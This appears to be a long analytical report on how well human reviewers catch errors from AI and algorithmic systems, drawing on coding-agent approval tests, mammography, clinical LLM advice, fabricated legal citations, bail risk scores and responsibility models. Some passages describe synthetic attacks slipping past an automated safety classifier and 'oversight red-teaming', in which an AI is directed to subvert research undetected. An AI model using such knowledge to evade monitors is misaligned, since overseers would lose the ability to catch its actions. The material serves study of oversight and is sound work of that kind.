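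Each tester saw only one planted command, so the average could mean that every tester would stop about one dangerous command in seven, or that a careful minority would stop all of them and the majority none. If people differ this much, a company could stop more dangerous commands by choosing who approves them, but if they are all alike, it would have to change the prompts or how many of them people see.

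Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier. It designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a set of clearly dangerous commands favors the classifier. The 75-percentage-point gap is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but an independent study should plant several errors per person, in people's own projects, and score the harmless prompts too.

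Data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures don't give a catch rate, because they leave out the harmful actions that users refused. The comparison is also uncertain because an AI model graded the harm and people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work.

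Researchers can test automated reviewers in the same way. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Tests of people also need secrecy, because reviewers can learn to recognise planted items without checking anything else more carefully. Errors written by experimenters may also be easier to catch than errors a system has selected because they pass review.

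### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Specialists also miss planted errors in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

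*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table also gives a false rejection rate, because a radiologist who rated a mammogram incorrectly when the suggestion was right must have rejected that suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rejected 20.3% of right suggestions, which is about the same as the share of wrong suggestions they corrected. Very experienced radiologists rejected slightly fewer right suggestions (17.7%) and corrected wrong ones at more than twice the rate of inexperienced radiologists, but they still gave the wrong rating in over half of the cases with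 a wrong suggestion. All of these catch rates may be too low, because they don't count cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong category.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually difficult, radiologists would have misjudged some of them anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the percentages directly to clinical practice, because the system was simulated. A deployed product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust, and radiologists who trust a more accurate product might catch fewer of its rare errors.

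A newer mammography study used eye tracking to examine where such errors arise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers also fixated less often and for less time then. They therefore seem to miss some cancers because they don't look, which is the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Telling radiologists to trust their own judgement would not help much if they had never looked at the relevant part of the image.

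Researchers also have to decide what counts as being misled by AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors, counted a response as automation bias if the trainee's rating or plan for the patient matched the AI's wrong suggestion. It scored ratings and plans separately, so the results could show when a trainee rated an image correctly but still adopted the wrong plan. This definition includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without AI. To exclude them, researchers need each trainee's unaided baseline or a comparison group without AI.

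### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give reasons for its answer, and its fluent, confident language may make wrong advice harder to reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this concern, which is plausible but untested. Trials of diagnosis show how much wrong advice affects doctors, but they don't test the same advice in plainer words.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six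 cases.

Doctors with error-free advice chose the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and those with partly wrong advice did so in 76.1%. The second figure averages altered and unaltered cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, they were right in about 62% of the altered ones. The adjusted difference between the groups was larger, at 18.3 percentage points, and the same calculation with that difference gives about 54%.

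That looks much better than the radiologists' results, but the trial measures the effect of offering wrong advice, not how often doctors caught it. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and a doctor who never opened the recommendation may have reached the right diagnosis without catching anything. The effect on doctors who read the advice was probably larger.

The comparison group received correct advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Correct advice greatly improved their accuracy, and wrong advice lowered it significantly below the baseline.

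In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a model's answer and tried again. After a biased answer, their second attempt was often no better than the first, or worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. But they also rated the biased answers less favourably, so many seem to have noticed that something was wrong. This kind of evidence calls for caution, because a doctor who distrusts the advice and keeps her own answer has resisted it, even though her score doesn't improve. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to almost 5,900.

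Warnings can improve results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

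The preprint presents this as a way to preserve clinical judgement. A red light may prompt a doctor to think again, but she may also reject a recommendation just because the light is red. She would then be deferring to three other systems instead of the original one. Researchers could distinguish these responses by also planting errors in the traffic light and checking how often doctors reject good advice marked red.

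### Erroneous drafts sent to patients

A doctor can edit an AI-drafted reply to a patient and still leave an error in it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the doctors had edited out the errors before sending the simulated replies.

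On average, doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and each one was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. According to epocrates, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts without editing them. In roughly a fifth to a third of cases, then, the doctor edited the draft without addressing the error. A clinic that treated any edit as evidence of review would have counted these replies as checked.

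Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. The exception may not have been unusually careful. If 20 doctors each had a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, the chance that at least one of them would catch all four would be about one in five.

In the survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Asking operators whether they trust a system is no substitute for testing them. But doctors also make mistakes in their own messages, and the experiment had no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch, so it doesn't show whether the drafts made replies less safe overall.

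### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide evidence of errors that passed review in practice. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers have filed documents that cite them. Anyone can catch this error by looking up the citation, so an invented case in a filing is strong evidence that nobody checked that citation, though the lawyer may have reviewed the rest of the document.

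Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about such material. It contained 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712, so the total tripled in less than ten months.

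Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He says the list doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court. Some parties may also have had no lawyer, and their filings would provide no evidence about professional review.

The count yields no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented citations they removed beforehand. Let A be the number of AI-assisted drafts, h the share that contain an invented citation, s the share of those that someone catches before filing, and d the share of the rest that end up in the database. Then

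number of cases = A × h × (1 − s) × d.

Suppose there were a million AI-assisted drafts, and half of the filings with invented citations reached the database. The 2,184 cases would then mean that people caught about 96% of the bad drafts if 10% of all drafts contained an invented citation, but only about 56% if 1% did. The rise since December is also ambiguous. Lawyers may have become less careful, but they may also have used AI more, and courts may have become better at noticing invented citations.

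Tests of legal software can supply only part of what is missing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates are for the tools' answers, not the drafts lawyers write with them, so they can't be used for h.

Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders on the use of AI, ethics opinions and training courses. UNC Law Library describes a change to court rules that requires filings to include a statement verifying that their authorities exist and their citations are accurate. This makes responsibility clearer, but a lawyer can still approve a draft and sign the statement without checking the citations. A law firm could measure how often its reviewers catch invented citations by planting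 some in internal drafts and, before filing, removing any that the reviewers missed.

### Auditing what people understand

An operator can catch a planted error without understanding the work. For example, a programmer might refuse every command that deletes files but not know what the rest of the program does. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research and checks whether its oversight would detect the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitors. In October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent experts, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

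The audit examines "contributions", such as completed experiments or changes to how a company trains a model. Each may consist of hundreds of commits or simultaneous agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. Auditors with access to the company's code and plans select some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as few human review comments.

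The auditors study the contribution before they notify the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. During the meeting, the team can use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers. Members must also disclose anything they learned after making the contribution, because the audit is meant to establish what they understood at the time.

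At least one person on the team must be able to answer for each important aspect of the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, but need only be familiar with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally knows.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. One critical gap causes a failure. The company must then pause the release, including internal use, of every system that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, and a failure must not affect anyone's performance review.

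Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If a share q of contributions would fail, the probability that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If auditors recognise every failure, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one when q is 25%. With q at 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. If auditors recognise only half of the failures, 17 audits have about a 90% chance of finding one when q is 25%. A small sample also gives a very rough estimate of q. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to almost 29%.

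Some experimental evidence suggests that using AI can reduce operators' understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. But these developers were learning something unfamiliar, and a senior researcher who delegates work in her own speciality may lose much less.

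Nobody has tried a comprehension audit in a company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature. They propose a pilot with no binding consequences. Failing an audit would eventually be expensive, so companies would have reason to press for lenient auditors, especially if the companies choose and pay the auditors themselves. The proposal includes mandatory outside audits and rotating auditors to reduce this pressure.

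### Relying on work one cannot explain

People have long relied on work they could not explain. Programmers use compilers whose code they have never read, doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and managers routinely approve the work of specialists. If this is reasonable, stopping a project because its team can't explain AI-written code may seem arbitrary.

The comparison with managers is weaker than it looks because a manager who can't explain a specialist's design can ask the specialist, who is responsible for it. Comprehension audits require only that some responsible person understands each part of the work, so they allow this arrangement but not work that no one understands.

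The compiler and drug examples are harder to answer because users rely on a record of performance. Many people have used a common compiler for years, and trials have tested the drug on patients, so people can reasonably trust both without knowing how they work. A change that an agent has just written has no such record, but tests could supply part of one. The disagreement is about whether testing and automated review can replace human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues argue that they can't until someone has proved them adequate, and point out that even researchers who want to fully automate AI research describe the safety of doing so as an open problem. Their standard seems stricter than necessary for a minor change that is easy to test and reverse. It is more persuasive for code that monitors AI systems, because a flaw there could also hide evidence of the failure.

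A team could pass an audit without having made the important choices. A researcher could study an agent's design closely enough to defend every part of it, then approve it without ever having considered an alternative.

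## How far a recommendation changes the operator's decision

Judges who never see a defendant's risk score still agree with it most of the time. A formula calculates the score from the defendant's record, and the judge hears much of that record in court. If the record includes five missed hearings, the score will be high, and the judge will probably be worried whether or not she sees the score.

Agreement is also frequent when one answer is much more common than the other. In a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who had not seen the score released about 75% of defendants without asking for money, and the score recommended this for about 64%. Even if their decisions had been unrelated to the recommendations, the two would have matched in about 57% of cases (0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36).

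### The with-and-without comparison

To measure influence, researchers have to subtract the agreement that would have occurred anyway. Let A be the recommendation, D(1) the operator's decision when she sees it and D(0) her decision in the same case when she doesn't. The net effect of showing the recommendation is

P(D(1) = A) − P(D(0) = A).

Nobody can observe how a judge would decide the same case both with and without seeing the score. But if cases are randomly assigned to come with or without the score, the two groups will be alike on average, and each supplies one of the two terms. The system must also produce a recommendation for the cases in which the operator doesn't see it, so that her decisions in those cases can be compared with it.

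The Dane County trial met both conditions. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime. The assessment involves nothing like a language model. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release on a signed promise to return to court.

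*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff in the trial calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which would come next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. In the preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give the counts:

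| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| | Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| | Decision matched recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Showing judges the score raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 9.5). Judges who didn't see the score disagreed with it in 30.1% of cases, so agreement could have risen by at most 30.1 points. The actual increase was about 19% of that maximum.

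A review of AI in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, in *Man and Machine*) reports that judges in the trial followed the score in 70% of cases. In the trial's table, however, 70% is the agreement rate for judges who had not seen the score. Judges who had seen it agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, and in most of those they would have agreed without seeing it.

### Changes that cancel out

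The share of defendants who had to post cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% without the score to 25.6% with it. But the score seems to have made judges stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges imposed it in 43.3% of cases without seeing the score and in 51.6% after seeing it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 14.9% of cases without the score and 11.4% with it, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

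The trial's final report, which covers all the cases, also found modest changes in the direction of the recommendations. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the report and gives figures for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime. Of these, 58% received a signature bond when the judge had no printout and 45% when the judge had one. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%. An average over all defendants would understate the score's effect on decisions about this group.

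### Why the net effect is a lower bound

The net effect is smaller than the share of decisions that changed if some judges moved away from the recommendation after seeing it. Let p be the share of cases in which the judge agrees with the recommendation only if she sees it, and q the share in which she agrees only if she doesn't. Then

net effect = p − q

share of decisions changed = p + q.

The trial measures only the difference between p and q, which is 5.6 percentage points. If q is zero, the printout changed 5.6% of decisions. If q is 5%, then p must be 10.6%, and the printout changed 15.6%. In the table, judges disagreed with the score in 24.5% of cases when they saw it and 30.1% when they didn't, so q can't be larger than 24.5% and p can't be larger than 30.1%. The printout therefore changed between 5.6% and 54.6% of decisions, before allowing for sampling error.

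The upper end of this range is very unlikely, because it would require judges to turn against the recommendation in a quarter of all cases just because they had seen it. But q is probably above zero. The printout included the criminal history behind the scores. A judge might have read about a conviction that nobody mentioned in court, then imposed cash bail although the recommendation was release.

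The 5.6 points may not come from the recommendation alone. Judges in both groups had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's record or his ties to the community. The printout added a reliable summary of the record, which could have changed decisions even without scores or advice. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also received the printout, so they may have argued differently. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, a trial would have to give every judge the criminal history and randomise only whether the recommendation appeared below it.

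Learning could bias the result in the opposite direction. The same judges handled cases with and without the printout. If they learned which defendants the formula rates as risky, their decisions without the printout could have agreed with the formula more often, making the score's influence seem smaller than it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases had no such effect. They included only each person's first arrest to make this assumption more credible, and they cite evidence consistent with it. Including only first arrests prevents a judge from remembering a defendant's score from an earlier case, but judges could still learn the formula from other defendants' cases.

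The analysis also reduces each decision to cash bail or a signature bond. A decision would count as unchanged if the score led the judge only to halve the amount of bail or add drug testing.

### Accuracy in the Dane County trial

A recommendation can change decisions without improving them. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: a signature bond followed by a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because it depends on what the defendant would have done under a different decision.

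Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the change in these errors. The share of defendants who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these defendants either receives a signature bond or has to post cash bail unnecessarily. If the score raises the share who receive a signature bond by one percentage point, it must lower the share who have to post cash bail unnecessarily by one point.

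An earlier version of the data, published by Imai and colleagues, illustrates the calculation. Defendants who received a signature bond and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. The two types of error together fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error in this simple comparison is about seven points either way. The 2025 analysis also found that the score made no significant difference to judges' accuracy, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

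Judges made the final decision in every case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have done alone. Even so, they found that following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. They also found that judges alone were the better choice if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The score alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

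Griffin and colleagues report that defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. This suggests that the score carried little information about risk in Dane County, so judges may have been right to give it little weight.

### Weight of advice

When operators give a number rather than a yes or no, researchers can measure how far each person moves towards the recommendation. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

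(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a judge estimates a 40% risk that a defendant will miss court, sees a tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 45%. She has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means she adopted it completely.

This measure detects influence that the with-and-without comparison misses. If the judge requires cash bail only when she puts the risk above 50%, moving her estimate from 40% to 45% doesn't change her decision. If she had started at 48% and given the advice the same weight, she would have ended at 51% and required bail, and a defendant who couldn't pay would have gone to jail.

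Like an average acceptance rate, an average weight can hide differences between operators. A value of 0.25 could mean that every operator moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that a quarter of them adopt it completely while the rest ignore it.

The calculation is unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. If a judge starts at 58%, sees 60% and settles on 63%, her weight of advice is 2.5, although she moved only five points. If the first answer equals the advice, the measure is undefined. Researchers can leave such cases out or limit the values to between 0 and 1, but either choice affects the average.

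A high weight isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgement. Let h be the typical size (standard deviation) of the operator's errors, a that of the system's errors, and r the correlation between them. If neither tends to be too high or too low overall, the weight that produces the most accurate final estimate is

(h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a).

If the operator's errors are typically 20 points, the system's are typically 10 and the two are uncorrelated, the best weight on the system's estimate is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because both rely on the same incomplete record, the best weight is 1. The operator should then adopt the system's estimate, because her own adds nothing useful. An operator who shares the same facts with a more accurate system can therefore be right to defer to it, even if the two estimates feel independent.

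Weight of advice requires an initial answer, and asking for one may change how people respond. A judge who has written down 40% may be reluctant to abandon it, which would lower the measured weight. Or she may take the request for a second answer as a sign that the first was wrong, which would raise it. To test this, researchers could ask only half of the people who receive advice to give an initial answer. If the final answers in the two halves differ on average, asking for an initial answer has affected the result.

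### Kentucky and Virginia

In both Kentucky and Virginia, the influence of risk scores declined after they became part of courts' everyday work. In the months after Kentucky first made risk assessments mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. The increase was greater for people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

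Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that higher risk scores led to longer prison sentences for people convicted of felonies in Virginia, and lower scores to shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that reforms in both states had little or no effect on overall incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. This is compatible with the Virginia finding, because longer sentences for some people and shorter ones for others can leave the total about the same, much as in Dane County. The report also found that judges differed greatly in how closely they followed the tools, so a small average effect may come from a few judges who follow the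 score closely and many who ignore it.

These studies are weaker evidence of influence than a randomised trial. When a state introduces a score for everyone, researchers have to compare decisions before and after, and other things may change at the same time, such as the instructions judges receive about whom to release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of defendants were jailed before the assessment was introduced, that would lower the share to about 39%, a much larger change than the one in cash bail in the randomised trial. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so their methods may explain the larger effect.

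The declines also limit what a short trial can show. The 1,891 cases from Dane County came from the trial's first 12 months. If judges there lost interest in the score as judges in Kentucky did, the 5.6 points would overstate its influence in later years.

The effect faded, whereas one would expect it to grow if automation bias increased with familiarity, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the Virginia result reassuring. But that result may not apply to other kinds of work. A judge who pays no attention to a score falls back on her own habits, which reduces the score's influence, but a programmer who pays no attention to a permission prompt usually approves it, which gives the agent more control. This difference could explain why judges followed their scores less over time, while testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts went on.

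A later version of the Virginia study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge would depart from the score's recommendation. Being Black was associated with longer sentences, and the other characteristics with more lenient ones. The judges were evidently using their own judgement, but the result for race suggests that some of it was biased.

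### Laboratory results

In laboratory experiments, participants predict whether defendants will reoffend but make no decisions about real people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases when they saw an algorithm's advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This is the share of individual predictions that changed, so it isn't directly comparable to the 5.6 points in Dane County. That figure is a difference between groups, in which changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

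The 7% is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so the switch fraction was probably higher. For example, if the advice had differed from the first answer in 28% of cases, and participants had changed their answers only in those cases, the switch fraction would have been 25%.

In an experiment described in the same review, Green and Chen compared people who received algorithmic advice with a control group. Those with advice predicted more accurately than the control group but significantly less accurately than the algorithm itself, so they would have done better on average by copying it. In Dane County, by contrast, the judges had information that the score lacked, and the score alone did worse.

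### Applying the comparison in medicine

The same design could show how much software changes a radiologist's reports. A hospital would run the software on every scan but display its output for a randomly chosen half. Because the radiologist and the software examine the same image, they would agree on most scans even when she couldn't see the output. If they agreed on 92% of scans without the display and 95% with it, the net effect would be only 3 points, but agreement could have risen by at most 8, so the display would have produced more than a third of the possible increase.

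Radiologists often know things about the patient that the software doesn't, such as symptoms or earlier illnesses. A hospital could randomise whether radiologists see the patient's history before reading the scan. If they followed the software less when they had the history, that would be some evidence that they use their own knowledge to judge its output.

Weight of advice can't be calculated from many trials of language models in medicine. The trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how far the advice moved doctors from what they would have decided without it. The study of rare blood diseases recorded diagnoses before and after the advice, which shows who switched, but weight of advice has to be calculated from numbers, not names of diseases. Doctors would have to state how probable they considered each diagnosis both times.

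### From risk scores to reasoned advice

The Dane County score gave judges numbers and a one-line recommendation. Results for that kind of advice may not carry over to a language model, which can write a page of argument about the individual defendant.

One reason to expect more influence from a language model is that it can use more of the information the operator has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts that a risk score uses from what only the judge notices, such as signs of remorse. A judge can reasonably reject a score because it leaves out something she knows. If a language model's recommendation uses and discusses the police officer's account and the letters from the defendant's employer, she has less reason to think it leaves something out. However, her initial decision would also match the recommendation more often, which would leave less room for a net effect.

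Reasons can also change a decision for the better. A judge who reads that a defendant missed two hearings because he was in hospital can check this and change her mind based on the evidence, whereas a bare score gives her nothing to check. Operators might therefore follow advice that comes with reasons more often and still decide for themselves.

In the Anthropic experiment, analysts chose the agent's favoured option in 86% of decisions, which suggests that an AI agent can influence decisions much more than a risk score can. Researchers had picked the favoured option at random, so if there were two options, uninfluenced analysts would have chosen it half the time, whatever their own preferences, and the net effect would be 36 percentage points. If there were three options, the net effect would be about 53 points. Both figures are more than six times the 5.6 points in Dane County.

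Fluent reasoning is only one possible explanation for the difference. The analysts may have had no strong opinion about which methods to choose, while the judges were making a familiar decision about a person's freedom after hearing from lawyers on both sides. The agent was also helping to do the work, so it could influence which options seemed practical.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3. They gave it the same information that the risk score uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Its choices would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' own decisions. No judge saw its advice, so the test shows how well the model would have decided alone but not how much its advice would have changed judges' decisions.

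A trial could separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the recommendation by keeping the recommendation the same and varying only the reasons given with it. One group of judges would see "cash bail" alone, a second would see it with accurate reasons drawn from the file, and a third would see it with equally fluent reasons that had no bearing on the case. A fourth group would see no recommendation. If irrelevant reasons increased agreement as much as accurate ones, judges would be responding to the presence of an argument without assessing it. If only accurate reasons increased agreement, the judges' own assessment of the evidence would explain at least part of the influence.

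## What the operator adds to the outcome

The bail trial in Dane County measured what the recommendation adds to the judge's decision, which is a separate question from what the judge adds to the recommendation. The judge's effect on actions is easy to compute, because the only actions that would change without her are those in which she overrode the score. In Dane County, judges overrode the score in 24.5% of the cases in which they saw it.

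An operator can change outcomes a lot without improving them, so the size of the change and the improvement need separate measures. Suppose a judge goes against an AI's risk score twice, jailing a defendant who would have come back to court and releasing one who then disappears. Both of her changes made the outcome worse.

### A measure based on uncertainty

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures the difference an operator makes to actions, based on how well someone could predict the action from the system's output alone. If the prediction would always be right, the operator contributes nothing of her own.

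The model expresses uncertainty as entropy, which is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90% chance of happening has 0.47 bits, and a certain event has none. For an action Z that takes each possible value z with probability p(z), the entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the system's output, Y. The operator's share is the part of the original uncertainty that remains:

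human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Suppose a system recommends approving half of all loan applications. A loan officer who follows every recommendation has a share of 0, because the recommendation fully determines her decision. An officer who overrides a tenth of the approvals and a tenth of the refusals has a share of 0.47, so the share is not the percentage of decisions that the operator changes.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a hypothetical weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and lets a person override any classification. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the system is and makes the best use of its output. The operator and the system observe different properties of each object, such as its appearance and its radar signature, so their errors are unrelated. The model also assumes that the operator, the system and the surroundings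 stay the same over time, and it ignores how long decisions take.

Under these assumptions, the operator's share depends mainly on how well she and the system can each tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. Her share falls below 20% if the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero if the system is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40% to 60% when both are good at the task and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor system gives her little information.

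The operator has the final say in all these cases. Her share is low because a rational person mostly follows a system that is much better than she is, for the same reason that the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model approves what her subordinate proposes.

The operator's share rises when she and the system's designers weigh mistakes differently. If the system is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is below 10% when they agree on how much evidence an attack requires, and between 40% and 50% when their thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. The system may be excellent at recognising targets, but its recommendations reflect its designers' view of how bad it is to hit a civilian, which differs from hers.

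The model gives the operator the same share whether an attack waits for her approval or goes ahead unless she stops it. By the same reasoning, approving a coding agent's commands one by one would count the same as watching it and interrupting. The two are equivalent only because the model leaves out time. A programmer can think about a permission prompt for as long as she likes, but she may have less than a second to interrupt a command that deletes a folder.

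### Testing the model's predictions

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the predicted shares with what people did. In two experiments, ninety students acted as quality inspectors. They decided whether each rectangle on a screen belonged to a group of longer, "defective" items or shorter, "intact" ones. The two groups overlapped, so the students could not be certain from length alone. A red or green light showed how an automated aid had classified the item.

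The researchers made the task harder for some participants by increasing the overlap, and they varied the aid's accuracy. In the second experiment, one aid also made a different trade-off, rejecting far more intact items so that almost no defective ones got through.

| Participant | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
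| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, with different priorities | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98, so the model ranked the situations well. But a high correlation doesn't rule out large errors in the predicted values, and weak participants with a strong aid that shared their priorities took about three and a half times the predicted share.

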